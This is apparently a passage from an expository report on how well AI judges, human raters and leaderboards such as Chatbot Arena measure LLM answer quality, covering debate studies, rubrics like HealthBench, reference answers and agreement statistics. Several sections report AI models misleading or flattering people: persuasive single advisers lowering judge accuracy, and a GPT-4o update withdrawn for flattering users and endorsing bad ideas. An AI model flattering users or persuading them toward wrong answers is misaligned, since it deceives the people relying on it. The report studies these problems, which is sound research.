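The earlier research that Wen had in mind seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY, with judges who never saw the story. In one condition, a single AI adviser who had read the story argued for one of the two answers, the wrong one half the time. In the other, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In both conditions, the judges then picked an answer.

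| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The team then made the models more persuasive. They had a model generate up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model, which hadn't seen the story either, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive models made the AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate when it had a single adviser.

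Persuasion helped in debates because the side with the right answer gained more from it. A debater who defends a wrong answer has to explain away passages that the opponent can quote. A single adviser can leave those passages out, and the judge doesn't know which questions to ask. Human judges with one adviser most often went wrong because they had failed to draw out the key quotations.

The judges also knew which quotations were real, because a program marked a quotation as verified only if its wording exactly matched the story. When the researchers removed the quotations and kept the arguments, the AI judge's accuracy fell in both conditions. The AI judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments mostly helped the side that was wrong.

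Wen's readers had neither an opponent to point out mistakes nor a program to flag invented quotations. They could have checked quotations against the passage themselves, but that takes time, and a real quotation can mislead out of context. People's confidence was also more reliable in Khan's debates. In those without questions from the judge, people were at least 75% sure on about two-thirds of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Wen's readers were more often fully confident in wrong answers on the reading task after the model was trained with RLHF.

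Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. A short story is also an unusually convenient source because it can't be wrong about its own characters, whereas a drug leaflet can be out of date. The judges and debaters differed only in what they had read, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a debater reasons better than the judge.

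An Arena voter sees two answers side by side, somewhat as in a debate, but neither model receives the other's answer, so neither can challenge it. If the answers conflict about drugs A and B, the voter learns that one of them is wrong but not which. A verified quotation from the leaflet would help her more than another paragraph from either chatbot.

### Confident answers and their errors

Raters are also misled by answers that nobody has optimized to mislead them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Paid online workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number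 of errors.

| Instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers got the order of accuracy exactly backwards. They judged the authoritative answers the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious answers were often shorter, which gave the models fewer chances to be wrong. The models are also from 2023, and the researchers weren't neutral, since they had designed the experiment. But a bias in their checking would have to be very large to turn 2.2% into 24.6%.

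The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for several kinds of error, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair. They agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), so this is another case of reliability without validity.

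Like the scores of some AI judges, people's ratings of separate qualities also depend on their overall impression. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer next to a prompt it had not been written for. This made the answer irrelevant but left its facts unchanged, yet the workers marked it as containing more factual errors. When a separate group gave each answer an overall score, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did.

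### Citations that support nothing

Citations should make an answer easier to check, since a reader can click on them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web. They added terms to the rating formula, as in the adjustment for length, to see which features of an answer went with winning. Voters preferred longer answers and answers with more citations.

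For about 800 conversations, the team also used an AI pipeline to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. On the study's normalized scale, one more unit of supporting citations multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.34 (e^0.29), and one more unit of irrelevant citations multiplies them by about 1.31. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

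This correlation may arise because models that search more widely both cite more irrelevant pages and write better answers. Testing whether the citations themselves win votes would require adding irrelevant ones to half of a set of identical answers. When other researchers added invented citations to wrong answers, even strong AI judges were misled in some cases, so hurried people probably would be too.

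Facts do influence votes, however. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena both with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters favored the one with search on requests for a specific fact. The team thinks this is because the search version's answers contained more exact figures, dates and names. Such details are usually a good sign when an answer is based on real pages, but a model can also invent them.

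Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties. Since only the user knows what she wanted, the 32% disagreement isn't an error rate.

### Models made to please

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they found it worse than models ranked below it. The leaderboard version turned out to differ from the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so people could see what voters had preferred, added the released version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

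Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users in a trial had liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off.

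No one measured how many wrong answers people accepted in either episode. A voter who enjoys a chattier model isn't making a mistake, and flattery is a different fault from a false claim. But in both cases, immediate approval rose for a model that users or its developer soon judged worse. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence from Wen's experiment, accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. They consider this a different problem from training on the judgments of paid raters, who are at least instructed to check the answers.

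### Choosing the best of 27

A developer can optimize for votes without training on them, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

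Their main objection is statistical. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the measured scores of N equally good versions, each with some random error, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ],

which means that the highest of several scores is, on average, higher than any one of them would be. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will come out about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues' own simulation is less clear, as they give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

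LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap and that any company may submit several versions. The intervals do overlap, since each extends about 20 points either way. But the overlap doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from the noise.

Arena's better reply was that the effect of luck shrinks as people vote on the published model. If a version is 20 points too high after its first 1,000 votes, and later votes are free of this bias, the excess will fall to about 2 points after 10,000. Arena also argued that real differences between versions don't distort the scores, since a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find their best model.

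That is true if the best model is the one voters like most. In another post, LMArena wrote that when testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This seems fair for tone and layout. But Khan and colleagues chose the most convincing of many arguments for a single adviser, and that made the judge less accurate. Choosing the favorite among 27 versions is similar for facts that voters don't check. Nobody has shown that Meta's 27 versions differed mainly in persuasiveness, but if they did, we couldn't tell from the votes alone.

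Companies also learn from the prompts and votes they receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. To test how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Some of that gain may be real skill at the kinds of request people make on the site.

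Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions each company could test, for example to three at a time. An earlier version of Arena's policy, published under the name LMArena, set no such limit but put a special mark on scores when more than ten versions had been in testing at once. Under the policy Arena (2026) last updated in April, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tests is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The company must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

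These rules should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but they don't change what voters reward. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, Arena now also measures some behavior directly. One score, which Arena revised in October 2026, measures how often a model's commands fail, and a failure counts against the model however well it explains what happened.

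## Do reference answers and rubrics make a judge more accurate?

Deciding whether the woman with the heart medicine can take drug B requires knowledge of pharmacology. If an AI judge's prompt includes a pharmacist's answer ("never combine A and B, however far apart"), the judge only has to detect that the chatbot's advice contradicts it. Matching an answer against supplied material is easier than assessing its quality directly. Benchmark makers supply a reference answer, a source document such as the drug leaflet, or a rubric, so the judge's verdicts depend partly on whoever wrote that material.

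### Grading with and without the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked six models' responses to all 200. AI judges then had to pick the right response from pairs in which one was right and one wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts in Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

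| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement from the expert's answer came on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer. Having the judge write its own solution first, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, helped only on questions the judge could already answer.

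GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem persists. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and two stages. The first stage, calibration, measures the judge model's knowledge of the task. The second measures how its verdicts change when the prompt includes a reference answer and when the position of that answer changes. Without a reference, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding one flipped as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human labels on a subset. Kranti and Vajjala recommend that anyone who plans to use a judge without references first compare its verdicts with and without them on a sample.

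"Too generous" only partly describes the strongest judge that researchers have tested this way. For *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was. A program computed the true answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of their answers were right. The judges saw the question and the system's answer, either alone, with the computed answer, or with the material the system had retrieved.

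| Judge | Material | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy reported (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
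| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

With the retrieved material, Claude rejected a third of the correct answers, but it accepted enough wrong ones that its total was almost exactly right. Without any material, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the one system that could query the database, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched text. When Qwen3-14B judged without material, it gave first place to a system that looked nothing up and was right 4.2% of the time.

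Once Claude had the computed answer, it was mostly comparing one number with another, so its near-perfect score probably wouldn't carry over to essays.

### What a source document adds

The retrieved passages hardly helped Claude because the median of hundreds of devices can't be worked out from eight passages. A source is more useful when it contains the fact in question. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked a chatbot what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the answer wasn't in its three passages. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

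Across a larger set of claims, giving the judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for a missing source, even though the three judges' prices differed at least tenfold. On one dataset, the judge found 98% as many errors with only the most relevant 11% of the source as it did with the full text.

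A reference answer can spoil this gain when a task has many good answers. On news summaries, precision is the share of a judge's complaints that point to real errors, and adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. The judge probably mistook true details missing from the reference for errors. In translation, where many versions are also acceptable, a reference made little difference. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports that adding one changed the judge's correlation with human ratings by less than 0.07 when the judge already had the original text.

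### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers can be wrong, and a wrong one can make a judge less accurate than having none. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They also edited expert references to make the final answer wrong while keeping the style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with experts was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited one. A reference from an unrelated question did not lower agreement (0.50). Agreement was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and people had verified, so checking a model's answer can replace most of the work of writing one.

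Some judges ignore references they can identify as false, which can keep errors in the references from affecting their grades. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference provided. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after a random swap, largely because judges rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

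Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge doesn't follow the reference. They are right when the world has changed since the judge's training and the reference is up to date. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that departs from it gives the better grade. Checking the references therefore matters more with a judge that follows them as closely as GPT-5 does, because it will apply their errors to every model on the leaderboard.

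Even a correct reference can make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while human raters put it at 72.0%. In almost all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, such as one that was consistent with the official answer but less specific.

### How HealthBench adds up its points

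A rubric suits tasks where one reference answer would be too narrow. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe content that an answer should avoid. In an example from the UK government's *HealthBench* documentation, an answer about insulin can earn five points because it "explains indication for insulin therapy". The AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program computes

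score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points.

Suppose physicians wrote five criteria for the question about drugs A and B: 10 points for warning against the combination, 4 for explaining how the body handles the drugs, 4 for listing warning signs, 2 for suggesting a pharmacist, and −10 for recommending a gap between doses. An answer can earn at most 20 points. The fluent answer that recommends a four-hour gap gets 4 + 4 + 2 − 10 = 0. A blunt two-sentence answer that warns her against the combination and suggests a pharmacist gets 10 + 2 = 12 points, or 60%.

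Without the negative criterion, the four-hour answer would score 50%. If the physicians then added 3 points each for a sympathetic tone and a clear layout, it could reach 62% while the blunt answer fell to 46%. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that adding points this way assumes each criterion contributes independently to quality. That assumption is false when one sentence in an answer could kill the patient. *ClinConsensus* uses thresholds instead, so that strength in one area can't make up for a serious gap in another.

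OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its decisions on single criteria with physicians' decisions. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that in this test of 60,896 examples, GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician on five of seven themes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeats the comparison on 3,000 examples, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

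So GPT-4.1 applies the criteria about as consistently as a physician does. The test doesn't check whether the criteria and their point values identify good answers. The figure of 0.681 also shows that physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion.

AI judges can agree with one another and still differ from physicians who apply the same rubrics. In *MedRealMM* (2026), another medical benchmark, based on Chinese online consultations, three AI judges gave average scores within 3% of one another, but physicians scored the same answers about 7 points higher. AI judges may also make the same errors on individual criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded 92 HealthBench items that a cheaper type of judge had graded wrongly. They gave the same wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their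 errors were independent.

Rubrics may help more against self-preference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two judges from different companies each scored their own answers and the other's within about 0.01 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale. The comparison included only one model per company, so it is weak evidence that the bias is absent elsewhere.

### Do rubric totals match experts' overall verdicts?

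*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far between scoring work with a rubric and picking the better of two pieces. It used 30 legal tasks with rubrics written by legal experts, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced work at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). For each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces of work with the rubric or picked the better one in each pair. The 51 lawyers made about 1,500 judgments of each kind.

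The lawyers' direct choices favored the higher level 66.9% of the time. When the researchers compared rubric totals instead, the higher level scored higher 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation against 1.9 for direct choices. After the researchers pooled the judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for direct choices and 0.150 for rubrics. These correlations exaggerate the difference because, with three levels and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

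In about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, work from different levels got the same points. A rubric can check whether a memo mentions a deadline, but competent work at every level will mention it. The instructions to Claude varied qualities such as depth, nuance and willingness to take a position, which are harder to put in a checklist.

But the direct choices may partly reflect a preference for length. The better work was usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker pieces to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers compare them again. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The label "excellent" also means only that the prompt asked for excellent work. The experiment therefore shows that rubric totals and overall verdicts can measure different things, but not which better measures legal quality.

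Scoring with a structured rubric can match experts' scores much more closely than scoring with generic principles. *RubricsTree* (2026) compares the two approaches on health advice. Agreement with six clinicians on overall scores was 0.876 with the rubric and 0.291 with the principles, out of a maximum of 1.

A total can also hide how essays scored on each criterion. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three readers score 24 AI essays and six student essays, all in Korean, on 16 criteria. The AI essays averaged 18 points higher out of 100, and every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The students had the highest or joint highest scores for creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on these criteria. With so few students, the 18-point gap means little, but the total would have misled anyone looking for original writers.

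### Can models write the rubrics?

Expert criteria are expensive, so developers increasingly have models write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* on 1,147 pairs of answers with human verdicts. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58% accuracy at best, and rubrics written by people improved accuracy by about 27 points. Letting the models generate more criteria or think for longer didn't close the gap.

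The models mostly missed requirements that the request implied but didn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. The number of criteria doesn't explain these omissions. In *Rubricon* (2026), five of the six automatic methods produced longer rubrics for HealthBench questions than the experts' own, which average 14.7 criteria.

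Human-written rubrics aren't always better. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics for long answers to research questions by how well their scores agree with human preferences. Rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40% of their comparisons, while human-written ones won 28%. A third kind, which the researchers designed, won 70%. Experts who write criteria from memory can also leave things out, so rubrics need testing whether a person or a model wrote them.

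### Opinion in the criteria

A critic could say that a rubric only moves expert opinion from grading the answers to writing the criteria. Someone decided that a warning is worth ten points and an explanation four, and different points could change which model ranks first. The experts may also disagree before they write any criteria. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians who compared medical answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47.

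Having experts set the criteria instead of grading each answer saves money, because a judge can apply the same criteria to any number of models. The same project paid 111 physicians to revise and approve 7,034 sets of criteria, which took 632 hours and cost about $15,200, or just over $2 a set.

Defenders of rubrics reply that narrow criteria can be checked one by one. Two people can agree more quickly on whether an answer names the symptoms of low blood sugar than on whether it is "good". Someone who thinks a criterion is wrong can also delete it and recompute every score, which is impossible with a bare preference for one answer. *ExecRubrics* turns criteria into programs where possible. Yang and colleagues, whose lawyers did worse with rubrics, still recommend them for finding out why one piece of work was judged better than another.

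This reply holds for judging whether an answer meets a criterion, as long as the judge follows the rubric, which some judges don't. It doesn't address the critic's objection about which criteria belong in the rubric. To answer that objection, the benchmark's maker needs evidence from outside the rubric, such as whether patients who followed high-scoring advice did better.

### A judge that counted corrections as errors

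A criterion can be narrow and easy to check but still measure the wrong thing. In June 2026, a preprint by Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents working in a team spread false beliefs to one another. Rodrigues has since withdrawn that claim in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

In the experiments, three agents (a planner, a booking agent and an adviser) planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. The preprint reported that the agents' hallucination rate rose from 49% to 66% when each agent could read everything its teammates wrote, and called this contamination. In a later, unpublished version of the experiment, an AI judge received six true facts about the trip and flagged any that an agent's output contradicted. The share of flagged facts rose from 29% to 55%.

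But the instructions told the agents to point out discrepancies. Suppose the planner does so by writing that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. The planner has caught the error, but the judge flags the sentence because it contains a value that contradicts the facts. Agents that read one another's messages will write more sentences like this even if none of them believes the error.

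Rodrigues couldn't rescore the June outputs because those runs had saved only the judge's summaries. For the later version, three judges from three companies labeled each fact in 1,832 outputs according to whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own or attributed it to someone else. The rise in flagged facts is then the sum of two changes:

change in wrong values mentioned = change in wrong values asserted + change in wrong values attributed.

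Between teams that shared everything and teams that shared nothing, this came to 0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220, allowing for rounding. When Rodrigues counted every mention, the three judges reproduced most of the original effect, so a more capable judge wouldn't have fixed the error. The effect disappeared when he counted only assertions. Of the 50 outputs in which the planner or adviser had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the correct destination. The new score could still detect real errors, rising by 0.12 when the researcher planted some.

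The correction also has limits. It rests on ten trials of the teams that shared everything. In a separate test with Llama agents, two of 40 outputs did adopt the wrong destination. The new labels also come from AI judges. Human labels for 120 of the outputs could be used to check the AI labels, but they are still pending.

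## When does agreement with human labels show that a judge is valid?

Researchers usually check an AI judge by comparing its scores with human labels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 scored legal answers from 1 to 5, and 83% of its scores were within a point of the human experts'. It also ranked the models much as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

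A judge with these figures can still make large errors. On average, GPT-5.4 scored one model's answers 1.04 points lower than the experts did and another's 0.36 points higher. That 1.4-point difference, on a five-point scale, is enough to rank a worse model above a better one. Agreement can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the answers.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose people and an AI judge assess the same 100 chatbot answers about drugs, and each pass 90. If the judge had picked its 90 at random without reading them, both would pass about 81 answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail about one (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on about 82% of the answers.

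Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the people agree on 86 answers, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The full counts show why it is so low:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 83 | 7 |
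| Judge fails | 7 | 3 |

The judge failed only three of the ten answers that people failed. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people on 90 of the 100, more than this judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

Some researchers distrust kappa when one label is much more common than the other. In the example, chance agreement is so high that each further disagreement lowers kappa by almost 0.06, compared with 0.02 if passes and failures were equally common. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for this reason and reports alternatives such as PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50%, so the judge above gets 0.72. But a judge that passed everything would get 0.80, which is a serious flaw in PABAK if the judge's purpose is to find bad answers.

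The two error rates are more informative than any single coefficient. This judge accepted 70% of the answers that people failed and rejected 8% of those they passed. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) recommends reporting both rates, overall and for each criterion. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points and was wrong on fewer than 5% of its checks. Nearly all its errors were lenient. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might have removed many of the errors.

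### Twenty-one judges, three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of answers, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

Chance accounts for only a small part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues give it as the explanation. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because the human verdicts are divided fairly evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. At that rate, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons.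 So Gemini usually chose the same winner as people when they chose one, but it often disagreed with them about whether there was a winner. Someone who reads "85% agreement" in a paper should therefore check whether the figure excludes ties.

A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. (This is a drop of 15 places, although the summary of the results gives the largest shift as 14.) Some of the drop is noise, because all the judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so tiny differences decided their ranks. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 and Llama scored 0.28, so its high rank on human preferences did not show that it could recognize a correct answer.

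Repeating the test doesn't reveal such weaknesses, because a judge that always picked the answer on the left would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen3 8B had the worst position bias, but also the highest repeatability of the judges tested for repeatability, at 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points.

### Labels that a word counter can match

Correcting for chance accounts only for the agreement that random guessing would produce. If human labelers prefer the longer answer in most pairs, a program that counts words will agree with them more often than chance without assessing quality.

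In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often such programs match the labels in five public sets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. Four of the sets consist of pairs, so guessing would match 50% of their labels.

| Label set | Labels matched by surface features |
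|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, which the predictors matched only slightly better than chance.

A judge that agrees with 85% of the MT-Bench votes is therefore 35 points above chance but only about 18 points above a program that ignores what the answers mean. To measure how much room a label set leaves for a judge to do better than such a program, Chen and colleagues suggest subtracting the program's agreement with the labels from people's agreement with them. If people matched 80% of the labels and the program matched 67%, only 13 points would be left.

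The predictors don't show that AI judges rely on length or formatting, since a judge can reach the same verdict for a better reason. They also don't show that the MT-Bench votes are bad, because Chen and colleagues can't tell whether longer answers were better or voters simply liked them. They could test only two cases in which a predictor was applied to a set it wasn't trained on. The predictors did much worse in those cases, so they mostly learned quirks of particular sets.

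Such quirks are hard to remove. RewardBench is designed to prevent judges from scoring well by favoring long answers, but it overcorrects. The preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench comes closest to 50% because it includes every answer in three styles, from plain to elaborate, and pairs them in all combinations.

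The problem is worst when a label records how somebody produced the text and no one has read the text to check the label. The label "excellent" in JudgmentBench was of this kind. In an earlier dataset built by some of Chen's team, surface features alone were enough to match 99.6% of the labels, so even high agreement with those labels is almost no evidence that a judge is valid.

### Does the verdict change when the meaning does?

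A more direct test is to edit the answers. As with the drug advice, the verdict should change when the meaning does, but not when only the style does. Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on judges meant to assess whether sentences in scientific writing claim more than their evidence supports.

Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "the method may improve performance in this basin". Some edits widened the claim, for instance to "all basins". Others strengthened it by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The harmless edits changed the format, word order or formality.

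Three people labeled all 478 edited pairs, because the test would have been circular if an AI model had decided which edits changed the meaning. They didn't know which sentence was the original, and the team kept only pairs where at least two labelers confirmed the intended effect. Different model families wrote the edits, screened them and acted as judges. Each judge gave graded scores, and the team set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged.

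| Judge | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Verdicts changed by meaningful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.2% | 40.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Average of all seven | 5.5% | 31.9% |

Of the judges in this table, Llama 4 Scout was the least affected by changes of style, but it also missed nine in ten changes of meaning. A study that tests only for bias can make an insensitive judge look good, because a judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would do perfectly on the harmless edits. Testing only meaningful edits is also of little use, because a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would do perfectly on those.

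The judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that strengthened one (38% against 26%). They detected only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge. In medicine, such an edit can change "may be safe" to "is safe".

The 32% is not a general estimate of how often judges miss errors, because all seven judges were small or inexpensive models and the edits were subtle. The best models of 2026 might do much better, and a judge may notice a subtle change but consider it too small to affect the verdict. Still, the result shows that a judge's resistance to superficial changes is not evidence that it will respond to substantive ones.

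The human labels also exposed a mistake in the test. The model that wrote the edits had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which Chen and colleagues had counted as harmless. In 67% of 46 cases in the first batch, most annotators thought the padding had changed the claim. They were right, because saying that a finding is well known adds a claim. The team filtered out such phrases, but annotators still disagreed about the remaining padding, so it was dropped from the harmless edits. Researchers who measure length bias by padding answers should check for the same problem.

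### When people may choose only one label

A validation set usually has one label per item, even when the instructions make more than one label defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the choice of a judge.

Suppose people and two judges assess whether answers about drugs could mislead a patient. Out of 100 answers, people consider 20 clearly misleading, 60 clearly fine and 20 arguable. When they have to choose, they call the arguable ones fine. Judge A sorts the answers into the same three groups but calls the arguable ones misleading when it has to choose. Judge B catches only 10 of the clearly misleading answers and considers the other 90 answers clearly fine.

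| | Agreement with people's single labels | Kappa | Answers flagged as possibly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 0.55 | 40 |
| Judge B | 90% | 0.62 | 10 |

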